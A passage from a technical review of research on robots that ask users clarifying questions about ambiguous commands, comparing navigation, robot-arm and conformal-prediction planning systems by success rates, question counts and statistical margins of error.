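The robot then picks the two most similar candidates and looks for an attribute that they share and the others lack. A separate language model scores how well each candidate's description supports each attribute. If another candidate clearly has the chosen attribute, the robot groups it with the pair. The robot asks the user whether the target has the attribute and removes the candidates that don't fit the answer. It repeats this until one candidate is left, asking at most four questions.

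Suppose the robot has found eight cabinets, four wooden and four white. If it asks "Is it wooden?" and the answer is yes, four remain. Two of these have a television on top, so a question about the television leaves two. If only one of those is beside a window, a third question identifies the cabinet. A yes-or-no question can at best halve the pool, so *n* equally likely candidates require about log₂ *n* questions. Asking "Is it this one?" about each of the eight cabinets in turn would take 4.4 questions on average. A question about a feature all eight share would eliminate none.

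ProCompNav doesn't always split the pool in half, because it starts from a pair of candidates. If only that pair has the chosen attribute each time, narrowing eight candidates to one takes 3.25 questions on average. With five candidates it takes 2.4, the lowest possible average for yes-or-no questions. The reported averages of 2.2 and 2.3 are slightly lower, probably because some pools had fewer than five candidates.

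The method works only if the target is among the candidates the robot has found. If the user means a ninth cabinet that the robot never found, three answers will still narrow the candidates to one cabinet, and the robot will go to it. The robot resumes exploring only if the user rejects an attribute that all the remaining candidates share. A false answer can also remove the target permanently.

Kwon and colleagues compared ProCompNav with AIUTA and with a hybrid that collects a pool of candidates but then asks an open-ended question about each one. All three used the same underlying model. The table gives success rates for categories that some earlier navigators had trained on, synonyms for such categories, and new categories. The other columns cover the first group.

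| Method | Success (familiar / synonyms / new) | Questions | Reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUTA, rerun | 10.5% / 15.3% / 8.9% | 1.2 | 109.5 |
| Pool with open-ended questions | 17.5% / 22.0% / 13.3% | 4.1 | 460.2 |
| ProCompNav | 23.7% / 28.1% / 17.0% | 2.2 | 4.2 |

For familiar categories, collecting a pool added 7.0 points and comparing the candidates added another 6.2. Asking yes-or-no questions about one candidate at a time shortened the replies to 7.5 tokens but didn't raise the hybrid's success, which was 17.2% of episodes, almost the same as with open-ended questions. The choice of question mattered more than the format. A version that chose yes-or-no questions without looking at the candidates' descriptions succeeded in 14.1% of episodes and reached the four-question limit in 56%, compared with 2% for ProCompNav.

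All of these robots asked questions, but the failure counts allow a rough estimate of how often a robot that asked none would have succeeded. The pool contained the target in 395 of the 831 episodes with familiar categories. A robot picking at random from five candidates would choose correctly in about 79 of them. ProCompNav failed to reach about a quarter of the targets it correctly chose, and at the same failure rate the random picker would succeed in about 60 episodes, or 7%. By this estimate, the answers added roughly 16 percentage points to the success rate. The true gain may be lower, because a random pick would do somewhat better if some pools were smaller or contained the target twice.

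Jang and Kim (2026), in *Context-Nav*, tested a robot that receives a full description of the object and asks no questions. It succeeded in 13.5%, 20.3% and 11.3% of episodes on the same three groups, less often than ProCompNav did with only the object's category and a few answers. The two systems also explore and choose objects differently, so these results don't show that a few answers help more than a full description.

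### Two studies of the people answering

Kwon and colleagues also ran two online studies, each with 20 volunteers. The participants looked at a picture of the target and answered questions from the logs of earlier simulated searches. Because no robot acted on their answers, the studies measured effort and preference but not success.

The first study compared yes-or-no questions with open-ended ones. All 20 participants preferred the yes-or-no version overall, and they chose it in 96 of 100 paired trials. The median response took 2.7 seconds for a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds for an open-ended one. Each participant answered 13 yes-or-no questions and 27 open-ended ones, so they may have preferred the yes-or-no version partly because it had fewer questions. At the median speeds, they would have spent roughly 7 seconds per object answering yes-or-no questions and 50 seconds answering open-ended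 ones.

In 89% of cases, people typed open-ended replies of three words or fewer, while the simulated user produced about 110 tokens per reply. The reduction from 460 tokens to 4 therefore greatly exaggerates how much typing ProCompNav would save a real person. The time saving is better evidence because it was measured with real people.

In the second study, participants answered three yes-or-no questions about each target. In one session the questions came all at once after a wait of almost three minutes, and in the other they came about a minute apart. Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred to get them all at once. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine, so this evidence is much weaker than the first study's.

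### Testing the questions without the search

A full search episode can take several minutes to simulate, and its result depends on navigation as well as questions. Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, therefore built QAsk-Nav, which tests questioning separately from navigation. The agent reads a description of the target, then sees pictures of look-alikes and finally of the target. For each picture, it can ask questions before deciding whether the object matches, and the episode ends at the first wrong decision. The team made the look-alikes by editing photographs, for instance by changing the color of a sofa or the painting above it.

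The table gives the average share of correct decisions per episode and the share of episodes with no mistakes. Light-CoNav is a small model that the team trained on about 16,000 examples of reasoning and questions.

| Agent | Correct decisions | Episodes without a mistake | Questions per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before that training | 8% | under 1% | 2.7 |
| AIUTA's questioning module | 30% | 20% | 1.1 |
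| Qwen3-VL-30B | 32% | 28% | 0.1 |
| Light-CoNav | 45% | 33% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 89% | 1.0 |

The untrained small model asked the most questions and did worst, while Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger Google model, asked about one question per picture and was nearly always right. The ranking of the smaller models depends on how much the description reveals. When the description gave only the category, AIUTA made 42% of its decisions correctly and Light-CoNav only 6%, because Light-CoNav tended to decide immediately instead of asking. When the description included color, surroundings and a distinctive feature, Light-CoNav rose to 68% and AIUTA fell to 20%. Light-CoNav did better overall, so an average over all the descriptions hides how much worse it did when the command was most ambiguous.

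Light-CoNav's large advantage over AIUTA in questioning made little difference to the search itself. Zorzi and colleagues ran both systems in CoIN-Bench's buildings using the most detailed kind of description, on which Light-CoNav had led by 68% to 20%. Light-CoNav succeeded in 12.2%, 14.2% and 9.6% of episodes on the benchmark's three parts, compared with 10.5%, 14.9% and 7.8% for AIUTA.

### The same robot with and without answers

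The cleanest comparison of a robot searching a building with and without asking questions comes from *VL-LN Bench* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The robot receives a command such as "Search for the chair" and can ask three kinds of question: what the target looks like, which way to go, and whether the object in front of it is the right one. A language model and a set of fixed rules answer, with access to the target's true location. Asking which way to go gets the robot directions but doesn't clarify the command. *Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of question its own penalty, with the largest for asking directions.

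Huang and colleagues trained one agent with dialogue and another without it, and sorted the results of 500 test episodes by outcome.

| Outcome | Without dialogue | With dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the target | 71 | 101 |
| Stopped at a look-alike | 159 | 145 |
| Got near the target but did not recognize it | 151 | 146 |
| Never got near the target | 89 | 71 |
| Stopped slightly too far from the target | 30 | 37 |

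Success rose from 14.2% to 20.2%, while the share of episodes in which the robot stopped at a look-alike fell only from 31.8% to 29.0%. That is 14 fewer episodes, compared with 18 fewer in which the robot never got near the target, so directions may have helped as much as clarification.

The team also tested the agent trained with dialogue under different limits on questions. It succeeded in 15.4% of episodes with no questions allowed, 15.8% with one, 18.6% with two and 20.2% with five. Results with three and four questions were slightly below those with two, by three episodes or fewer. With no questions allowed, the agent still did slightly better than the one trained without dialogue, so losing the ability to ask didn't cripple it the way it apparently crippled the agent of Zhou and colleagues. Allowing one question added almost nothing because the robot usually used it to ask about the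 target's appearance, and then couldn't ask whether an object it had found was the target.

Some of the 4.8-point gain had little to do with ambiguity. When the command described the target completely, the same agent succeeded in 21.8% of episodes if nobody answered its questions and 25.0% if someone did. Those answers added 3.2 points, presumably by giving directions and confirmation. If they added as much under ambiguous commands, resolving the ambiguity accounts for only 1.6 points, or eight episodes out of 500. The differences are too small to divide the gain precisely, but the benefit of clarification in this test was modest.

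A robot can also benefit more from answers by remembering them. *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) marks directions on a lasting map and labels each candidate as confirmed, rejected or undecided. It succeeded in 25.4% of episodes on the same benchmark, compared with 20.2% for Huang and colleagues' agent. SAIN also uses different methods to explore and recognize objects, so storing the answers may explain only part of the improvement.

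### Failures that no answer repairs

Most of ProCompNav's failures happened outside the dialogue. It failed in 634 of the 831 episodes with familiar categories. In 436 of these, the target never entered the pool because the robot didn't find it or didn't recognize what kind of object it was, such as a cabinet. In another 64, the robot chose correctly but failed to reach the object. These two groups account for 79% of the failures.

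In the remaining 134 failures, the robot removed the target from the pool while asking questions. A second model reviewed these cases and traced 72 of them to descriptions that left out a real attribute or included a false one. It disagreed with the simulated user's answer in 35, some of which depended on judgment, such as whether a shade counts as light brown. If the robot had never removed the target by mistake but still failed to reach a quarter of the objects it chose, its success rate would have risen from 23.7% to about 36%. Reaching every target in the pool as well would have raised it to 47.5%. Any further gain would require better exploration or detection.

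Giving the robot more information in advance had little effect. Kwon and colleagues added up to three facts about the target to the command in 621 episodes, and ProCompNav's success rate rose from 21.9% with no facts to 22.4% with three. Zorzi and colleagues report that better descriptions raised AIUTA's success rate by 3.0, 0.5 and 1.2 points on the three parts of CoIN-Bench. Their figures before this change match those Taioli and colleagues obtained with only a category, so the gains probably include the benefit of having a full description at all.

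The search wasn't harder overall when other objects looked more like the target. Kwon and colleagues grouped episodes by this similarity, and ProCompNav succeeded in 31.8% of episodes in the most similar group and 22.9% in the least similar. AIUTA and the hybrid also did best in the most similar group. Other differences between the episodes, perhaps in how easy the objects were to find, must have mattered more.

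People did far better than the trained agent while asking about as many questions. In 100 of the VL-LN episodes, people steering through the simulated buildings found the target 93% of the time and asked another person two questions on average. The trained agent, also with a person answering, asked 1.5 questions on average and succeeded 16% of the time. People see and explore better than the agent, but they also choose better questions, which explains part of the gap. People still sometimes stopped at a look-alike. In one kind of failure that Huang and colleagues describe, the person saw only one candidate in a room, assumed it was the target and stopped without asking.

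## Experiments with physical robot arms

Unlike the simulated robot in Ask-to-Act, a real arm can choose the right cup and then drop it. Hardware trials therefore test how well the arm both chooses and handles objects, but a user's answer improves only the choice. Each trial also takes time to set up, and the comparisons below use 18 to 240 trials per agent.

### Picking objects out of clutter

In *Interactively Picking Real-World Objects with Unconstrained Spoken Language Instructions*, Hatori, Kikuchi and colleagues (2017) connected an industrial FANUC arm with a suction gripper to a program that interprets ordinary speech. The arm stood over four boxes of household goods, and an operator told it to move one object to another box. The program scored how well each object matched the operator's words. If another object scored almost as high as the best match, the program highlighted the candidates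 on a screen and asked for more detail. If the instruction was still ambiguous after two rounds of clarification, the trial counted as a failure.

Seven operators from outside the project gave the robot 97 commands. It chose the right object in 73 trials (75.3%) and completed the move in 71 (73.2%). Only two of the 26 failures happened after a correct choice, although the suction gripper had trouble with sponges and sometimes dented empty cans. The robot asked 44 questions, or 0.45 per command.

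The operators chose their own words, so only some commands were ambiguous. The arm also never ran without questions, so these trials don't show how much the answers helped. Hatori and colleagues measured that with photographs and written instructions. Their program picked the right object for 88.0% of instructions without clarification and 92.7% with it. A second person's description of the same object served as the answer. The program had classified 21% of the instructions as ambiguous, and its top choice was right for 63.6% of those. The overall gain of 4.7 points implies that clarification raised accuracy in this group to about 85%.

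Even when it could ask questions, the physical robot chose the correct object less often than the program had on photographs without asking any. Hatori and colleagues attribute this to the camera position and the lighting, which could make an object the operator called orange look red to the system. Answers that mention color are little help in that case.

Some later hardware studies compared ways of asking but did not include a robot that asked nothing. In *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), eight people answered specific questions such as "do you mean this red cup?" and eight others answered a generic question while the robot pointed. Everyone eventually got the robot to the right object, so the study could only compare how long the two methods took.

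Yang, Lou and Choi (2022), in *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation*, compared a robot that could ask questions with one that could not. They tested both on a Franka Panda arm with the same 70 arrangements of eight to ten objects, each with an ambiguous command. The silent robot took the object that best matched the command and was right 32 times (45.7%). The asking robot used the same matching model but could also ask about color or location, or point at an object and ask whether it was the right one. It was right 64 times (91.4%) and asked 2.03 questions on average.

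A third robot picked its questions at random from the same menu and was right 55 times, with 3.74 questions on average. Asking random questions therefore accounted for 23 of the 32 extra successes. Choosing questions carefully added the other nine and almost halved the number asked. Yang and colleagues describe the 91.4% as selection accuracy, so it probably excludes failed grasps. They don't give the number of participants or break down the six remaining errors.

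### Clear, ambiguous and impossible commands

CLARA, one of the methods that Rana and colleagues later compared with their own, also ran on a real arm. Park, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *CLARA*, had a UR5e arm hand drinks and other objects to people. They tested 18 set-ups: six with a clear command, six with an ambiguous one such as "give something to drink to someone", and six with a command the robot could not carry out, such as wiping the desk. Four people took part in each scene and answered the robot's questions. (*CLARA* (2026) is an unrelated system, and its developers leave operation on real robots to future work.)

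Park and colleagues detect uncertainty by having a language model plan the same task 15 times, varying the worked examples and the order of the listed objects. If the plans name very different objects or people, the command counts as uncertain. The model then assesses whether the robot can do the uncertain task, and if it can, the robot asks a question. The cut-off is the 80th percentile of uncertainty scores on clear commands, so about one clear command in five will count as uncertain.

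The comparison agent is the same robot before it has asked anything. The table shows results with two OpenAI language models.

| Language model | Success before questions | Success after | Asked when clear / ambiguous / impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 55% | 33% / 100% / 33% |
| InstructGPT | 38% | 67% | 17% / 83% / 0% |

Park and colleagues don't divide the hardware success rates by type of command, but the gain on ambiguous commands can be estimated. The rates fit 18 trials per model, with InstructGPT's successes rising from 7 to 12. The model asked questions in only six set-ups, five ambiguous and one clear. If answers changed the outcome only where it had asked, at least four of the five new successes came from the six ambiguous commands, a gain of at least 67 percentage points, compared with 28 for the whole set. Park and colleagues do report the types separately for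 their simulated tabletop test, where InstructGPT's success rate rose from 16.6% to 55.6% on ambiguous commands and from 38.3% to 39.8% on clear ones.

The reported failures in the hardware experiments began before the arm moved. In one, the vision model missed a Red Bull can, so the robot treated a clear command as impossible. In another, the language model accepted a Starbucks can as "a coffee with a sleeve". Some questions were also incomplete. For example, when a command specified neither the drink nor the recipient, the robot asked only about the recipient.

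*PROGrasp* (2023) used open-ended dialogue on a real robot arm for users who state an intention without naming the type of object.

### A comparison robot that takes no instructions

In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) describe AmbResVLM, a vision-language model trained to notice ambiguity and ask about it. They report that it raised a real robot's average success rate from 69.6% to 97.1%. Each agent attempted 240 episodes, covering three tasks under four conditions. The tasks were placing a cup on a tray, a bowl next to a mug, and bread on a baking tray.

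Both robots learned each task from five demonstrations. One used AmbResVLM to locate the objects from the user's words and answers. The other looked for whatever most resembled the objects in the demonstrations, and the user could not tell it which cup to take. The table shows the success rates for each condition, averaged over the three tasks.

| Condition | Comparison robot | With AmbResVLM |
|---|---|---|
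| All objects distinct | 97% | 98% |
| Other objects share the target's color | 95% | 98% |
| Several of a kind, user wants the demonstrated one | 77% | 95% |
| Several of a kind, user wants a different one | 10% | 97% |

In the first two conditions, which made up half of the episodes, only one object fit the command, so those episodes were not ambiguous in the sense used here. The gain was 2.5 points in those episodes and 52.5 points (from 43.3% to 95.8%) in the other half.

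Most of that gain came from the last condition, in which the comparison robot kept reaching for the blue cup it knew from the demonstrations when the user wanted the yellow one. Guessing between the two cups would have done much better than its 10%. In the third condition, the same habit helped because the user wanted the familiar object. Over both conditions, the comparison robot did about as well as if it had guessed between two objects. The 52.5 points are therefore a reasonable estimate of how much it helps to know which object the user means, though they also include any benefit of AmbResVLM's better vision.

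Chisari and colleagues count finding the object and finishing the task separately. AmbResVLM's robot failed seven times, three times because it located the wrong object and four times because it mishandled the object. The comparison robot failed 73 times, and 65 of those failures were in locating the object.

Their separate test on photographs suggests that the model also asks many unneeded questions. Half of the commands in that test were ambiguous, and on real-world images the model had a precision of 48% and a recall of 78%. These figures imply that it flagged about 85% of the clear commands as ambiguous, compared with 78% of the ambiguous ones. Unneeded questions do not lower a success rate, so the 97.1% does not reflect them.

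### Dialogue joined to motor control

Ask-to-Clarify combines a small vision-language model, which conducts the dialogue, with a separate model that turns camera images into continuous arm movements. Lin and colleagues trained the dialogue model first and then froze it. When they let it keep learning during motor training, it lost its ability to resolve ambiguous commands and the robot failed completely.

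The system controlled an xArm 7 robot arm in 11 tasks, with 20 trials of each. Every command was ambiguous. For example, the user said "Put the fruit on the plate" but wanted a particular fruit, which could be the apple, the peach or the orange. The robot succeeded in 82.7% of trials. Among the comparison robots that received the instruction with the ambiguity resolved, the best one used a control model called π0 and succeeded in 79.1%.

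Lin and colleagues also gave the resolved instruction to their own robot, and its success rate hardly changed, so the dialogue must have recovered nearly all the missing information. But no robot in the experiment had to act on the ambiguous command without asking, so the results don't directly show how much better asking is than guessing.

Nine of the tasks have three possible targets and two have two possible arrangements, so a robot that guessed at random would choose correctly about 36% of the time. If it handled objects as well as Ask-to-Clarify, it would succeed in about 30% of trials. By this estimate, asking would raise the success rate by roughly 52 percentage points, almost the same as the gain in the ambiguous half of Chisari and colleagues' experiment.

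### How a weak grip hides a good answer

If a robot handles every object equally well, its success rate is a product:

Success rate = share of trials with the right choice × share of right choices it carries out

Gain from asking = (right choices with answers − right choices without) × share of right choices it carries out

In Hatori and colleagues' trials, the robot completed 71 of the 73 moves (97%) for which it had chosen the right object, so almost all the benefit of better choices would show up in completed moves. If the gripper failed half the time, the measured benefit of the same answers would be about half as large.

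The four groups of tasks in Ask-to-Clarify differ in this way. The table shows estimates of how well a robot that guesses would do with the same arm, assuming that the dialogue always identified the right target. The figure for pouring is calculated from the overall success rate and the rates for the other three groups.

| Task | With questions | Guessing (estimate) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring from one of three cups | 100% | 33% | 67 points |
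| Placing one of three fruits | 93% | 31% | 62 points |
| Stacking two blocks in one of two orders | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
| Dropping one of three cubes through a slot | 50% | 17% | 33 points |

Answers were equally informative about which cube to drop and which cup to pour from, but the gain in success was only half as large for the cubes because the arm often missed the slot. Success tripled in both tasks, so the ratio reflects how much the answers improved the robot's choices better than the difference does. The gain for stacking was smaller because a guess between only two options is right more often.

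Two other robots in the experiment show how much poor handling of objects can reduce success. Both used the same large model to question the user and work out what the command meant. One passed the result to π0 and succeeded in 78.2% of trials. The other estimated each object's position once, then followed a fixed path without correcting it, and succeeded in 8.6%. For the second robot, replacing random guesses with perfect answers would raise the success rate by only five or six percentage points.

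Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that also checks whether the arm can do what the user wants. They object that the system of Ren and colleagues, which ran on real arms too, assumes the robot can carry out any plan it selects. Their own system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and asks a question if more than one result might be what the user meant. If no result fits the request, it stops and asks for physical help.

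The team tested the system on a Franka arm with 20 clear commands and 20 ambiguous ones, such as "move the cup to a bin" with two bins on the table. The comparison robot received the same commands and chose among movements in a similar way, but without calibrated uncertainty or questions. On the ambiguous commands, the new system succeeded in 13 trials and made two failed attempts, while the comparison robot succeeded in 10 and made eight failed attempts. In the other five trials, the new system correctly recognized that none of its sampled movements would work, so knowing the right bin could not help. After the team trained the arm on human corrections, it succeeded on 16 of the 20 ambiguous commands.

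### How much could be chance

Suppose an asking robot succeeds in 50 of 100 trials and a direct-acting robot in 33 of 100. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured over *n*₁ and *n*₂ separate trials, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The 95% margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.0025 + 0.0022), or about 13 points either way. The measured gain of 17 points is therefore probably real, but the true gain could plausibly be as small as 4 points or as large as 30. The table applies the same formula to the hardware comparisons.

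| Comparison | Trials per agent | Difference in success | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, silent or asking | 70 | 46 points | ±13 |
| Park and colleagues, GPT-3.5, before or after questions | 18 | 33 points | ±30 |
| Park and colleagues, InstructGPT, before or after questions | 18 | 28 points | ±31 |
| Chisari and colleagues, ambiguous half | 120 | 53 points | ±10 |
| Chisari and colleagues, unambiguous half | 120 | 3 points | ±4 |
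| Lin and colleagues, asking or π0 with full instruction | 220 | 4 points | ±7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, ambiguous commands | 20 | 15 points | ±30 |

The gains that Yang and Chisari and their colleagues measured on ambiguous commands are far too large to be due to chance. Lin and colleagues did not show that their robot outperforms π0, but it didn't need to, since π0 had the full instruction. The 15-point gain in Yuan and colleagues' test could easily be due to chance. They would have needed about 80 ambiguous commands per robot to reduce the margin of error to 15 points.

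The formula understates the evidence from Park and colleagues because it treats the results before and after questions as separate trials, when they come from the same 18 set-ups. With InstructGPT, the robot asked in six set-ups and had a net gain of five successes, so no answer can have turned a success into a failure. If answers were as likely to do harm as good, five changes would all be gains one time in 32. That is fairly good evidence that the answers helped, but 18 set-ups are too few to say by how much.

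For larger experiments, the margin of error can be too small, because it accounts only for chance variation within the chosen tasks. Chisari and colleagues also tested a version of AmbResVLM that used worked examples instead of extra training. On the cup and bowl tasks, it succeeded in 97.5% of episodes, compared with 70% for the robot that never asked questions. On the bread task, it could not find the baking tray and succeeded in 9% of episodes, compared with 69% for the robot that never asked. Over all three tasks, it scored slightly lower than that robot.

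## Fixing the error rate in advance and counting the questions

In the experiments described so far, the robot asked as often as its design or question budget allowed, and the researchers measured how often it succeeded. Ren and colleagues instead let the user decide in advance how many mistakes to tolerate, say 15 in every 100 commands, and measured how many questions the robot needed to stay within that limit. Their system, KnowNo, relies on conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that uses a model's scores for the right answers in past cases to determine which answers to keep as possibilities in a new one.

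### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

Suppose a kitchen robot has a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi in front of it. There are two drawers, and the user tells it to put the Coke in "the drawer". KnowNo goes through four steps:

1. **List.** A language model reads a description of the scene and the command, and proposes four different actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
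2. **Score.** The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probabilities it gives to the letters A to E become the scores.
3. **Cut.** The program removes every option that scores below a cut-off.
4. **Act or ask.** If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the options that are left, and the person halts it if none of them is right.

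To set the cut-off, Ren and colleagues drew 400 scenarios at random from the same distribution as the test scenarios and labelled the right option in each. They then calculated an error score, κ, for each scenario:

κ = 1 − (the model's score for the right option)

Let ε be the tolerated error rate and *N* the number of calibration scenarios. The brackets below mean rounding up.

*q* = the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest value of κ

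Cut-off = 1 − *q*

With 400 scenarios and a tolerated error rate of 15%, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so *q* is the 341st smallest κ. If a new scenario comes from the same source, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. It is among the lowest 341 with probability 341/401, or about 85%, and in those cases the right option is kept.

The table applies three error limits to the Coke command. The scores and cut-offs are invented.

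| Option | Score | 25% errors allowed (cut-off 0.38) | 15% allowed (cut-off 0.20) | 5% allowed (cut-off 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke in the top drawer | 0.48 | kept | kept | kept |
| Coke in the bottom drawer | 0.31 | removed | kept | kept |
| Pick up the Coke | 0.12 | removed | removed | kept |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | removed | removed | removed |
| Pick up the Pepsi | 0.04 | removed | removed | removed |
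| **What the robot does** | | acts | asks, two options | asks, three options |

This works even if the scores are inaccurate. A poor model gives many correct options low scores during calibration, which lowers the cut-off. More options then pass it, so the robot asks more often.

The error limit is an average over all commands, so the robot may still guess wrong on ambiguous ones as long as its overall error rate stays within the limit. In one published example, the user said "Put the soda in the drawer" and the method kept only the top drawer as an option. The robot didn't ask, and it was right only because this user happened to mean the top drawer. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to a bias in the language model. Their test made each drawer the target equally often for commands like this, so the same bias would put the soda in the wrong drawer half the time.

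An unusually easy set of calibration scenarios would also make the cut-off too high. With 400 scenarios and a nominal 85% target, the true rate would fall below about 81% for about 1% of calibration sets. Ren and colleagues tightened the cut-off to be 99% sure of reaching the target, which by their formula means calibrating for about 89%.

### Tasks with several steps

If a robot gets each of three steps right 85% of the time, independently, it completes 61% of tasks without a mistake. Calibrating each step separately would also undermine the statistical argument, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

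KnowNo treats a whole task as one case. A task's score is the lowest score that the model gave to a right action at any step, so a task whose right actions scored 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 gets 0.4. The program computes a cut-off from these task scores and applies it at every step. If the lowest-scoring right action passes the cut-off, the others do too, so the error limit holds for the whole task. The cut-off is lower as a result, which can lead to extra questions at easy steps.

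### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues tested a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls in response to three kinds of vague commands, with 200 trials per method for each kind. At an 85% target, KnowNo's success rates stayed closer to the target overall than those of the other methods, but its help rate depended on the wording. It asked in 18% of trials when the command used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, in 69% when the direction was vague, and in 79% when the number was vague.

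Most of the questions about numbers were probably unavoidable. "A few blocks" meant either two or three. If users meant each equally often, a guess would be wrong half the time. A robot with a 15% error limit could then guess on at most 30% of these commands and would have to ask about the rest.

The multiple-choice format also reduced the number of questions the robot asked. When the team instead scored each action by the probability of the whole sentence, which penalizes longer sentences, the robot asked about every command with a vague number.

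Simple Set was the main method that asks questions compared with KnowNo on physical robots. It ranks the options by score and includes them in order until their scores add up to the target, without calibration. With a 75% target in the food-sorting test, it asked at 87% of steps. To compare the two methods at equal accuracy, Ren and colleagues lowered Simple Set's target until it made as many planning errors as KnowNo in simulation. The table also includes the "No Help" agent, which never asks.

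| Test and KnowNo's target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of commands |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of commands |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo raised the share of right plans by 35 percentage points in food sorting and 25 in the kitchen, compared with never asking. With three items to sort, it asked about 1.7 questions per trial, or about five for each additional right plan. In the kitchen, it asked just under three questions for each additional right plan.

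Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needs 10% to 24% less help than the baselines, though these figures appear to be percentage points. In both hardware tests, the help rate was 14 points lower than Simple Set's, a relative reduction of 17% to 19%. The 24% figure comes from simulation at particular success levels. When help was counted by trial instead of by step, the reduction in food sorting was only 8 points, from 100% to 92%.

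In another test with two arms, every command was ambiguous, usually because it left out which arm to use. At an 85% target, the robot had the right plan 84% of the time but asked a question on 92% of commands, because a fixed error limit saves few questions when nearly every command needs one.

The team also tried other language models on the kitchen commands, without running the robot. GPT-3.5 favored options D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still produced the right plan 87% of the time, but its help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

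### What the error limit leaves out

The limit applies to the plan, not to the movements that carry it out. In the kitchen, the robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time, so it completed 76% of tasks when the target was 85%.

It also doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking. The kitchen robot acted without asking on 33% of all commands and had the wrong plan on 13% of all commands. Between 0% and 39% of the actions it took without asking were wrong, depending on how many of those wrong plans ended with the person halting the robot.

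Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, proposed more specific measures. Their *overstep rate* is the share of wrong choices among those the robot makes without asking. Their *overask rate* is the share of clear commands about which the robot asks an unneeded question. They also point out that if a robot told to bring a soda offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, KnowNo's success measure would count this as correct because the right drink is on the list, even though an apple is not a soda.

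Liang and colleagues address this by improving the model's reasoning before it scores the options. For each of 400 example tasks, a person marks the acceptable actions and a language model explains why they are acceptable. When a new command arrives, the program retrieves the three examples with the most similar instructions, and the model follows their reasoning to assess the new options. Conformal prediction then works as before. They report that this method keeps the statistical guarantee and that the robot asks fewer unneeded questions.

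KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that people always choose the right option when the robot offers it. If they chose wrongly one time in ten, up to 6.7 more kitchen commands in every 100 would fail. A stricter error limit would not solve this, because the robot would ask more questions and receive more wrong answers.

### How the language model affects the help rate

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams of robots. In its system, S-ATLAS, the robots take turns choosing from a fixed list of 28 actions, and each robot's language model receives the earlier choices as part of its input. In tests on 110 simulated household missions with 1 to 15 robots, S-ATLAS with GPT-3.5 planned 94.59% of missions correctly at a 90% target and 96.57% at a 95% target.

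The table shows how often the robots needed a person's help. The success rates without help are averages calculated from the results for each team size.

| Language model | Success without help | Help rate, 90% target | Help rate, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 56% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 23% | 25% | 40% |

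GPT-3.5 almost reached the 90% target without help, so questions added only about seven points. The rates are per decision. Three robots planning nine steps each make 27 decisions, so a help rate of 4.4% means about 1.2 questions per mission.

Each of these success rates is an average over many calibration sets, whereas a user would normally have only one. With only 30 missions in each set, the true success rate at a 90% target would typically vary by about five points in either direction from one set to the next.

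Choosing for one robot at a time, as S-ATLAS does, also reduced the number of questions. A KnowNo-style planner choosing for two robots jointly had to score 784 combinations. With Llama 2 and a 90% target, it needed help with 88% of its decisions, compared with 29% for S-ATLAS.

Most of these are not clarifying questions in the sense used here. A typical mission, such as delivering the bread, apple and tomato to the table, is clear, and the robots needed help because the model was uncertain about the next action. The help rates therefore show how many questions a user must answer when the planner is weak, and they provide little evidence about ambiguous commands.

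The same is true of most missions in HERACLEs, a planner for a single mobile robot described in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The user writes a logical formula that links short instructions, for example so that the robot delivers the pen only after an apple or a drink. A conventional planning program selects the next instruction, and a language model plans the actions for it. If the model is unsure, the robot first looks for another instruction that would also advance the mission, and asks the user only if there is none. When told to bring a drink in a room with both water and Coke, the robot asked because no other instruction would have advanced the mission.

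Across 111 missions, HERACLEs succeeded 91% to 93.3% of the time at a 90% target and 97.2% to 98.1% at a 95% target, depending on the language model. KnowNo received the same missions as ordinary text. The table shows both systems' help rates.

| Language model | HERACLEs, 90% / 95% target | KnowNo, 90% / 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 9% / 12% | 81% / 87% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 20% / 24% | 67% / 71% |

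Dividing the mission into short instructions accounts for much of the difference. The team gave HERACLEs the same mission, to deliver four objects, in several forms. The help rate was 10% when each object had its own instruction, 35% when one instruction covered two objects, 50% when it covered three, and 85% when it covered all four. With shorter instructions, the user answers fewer questions but has to write a more detailed mission at the start.

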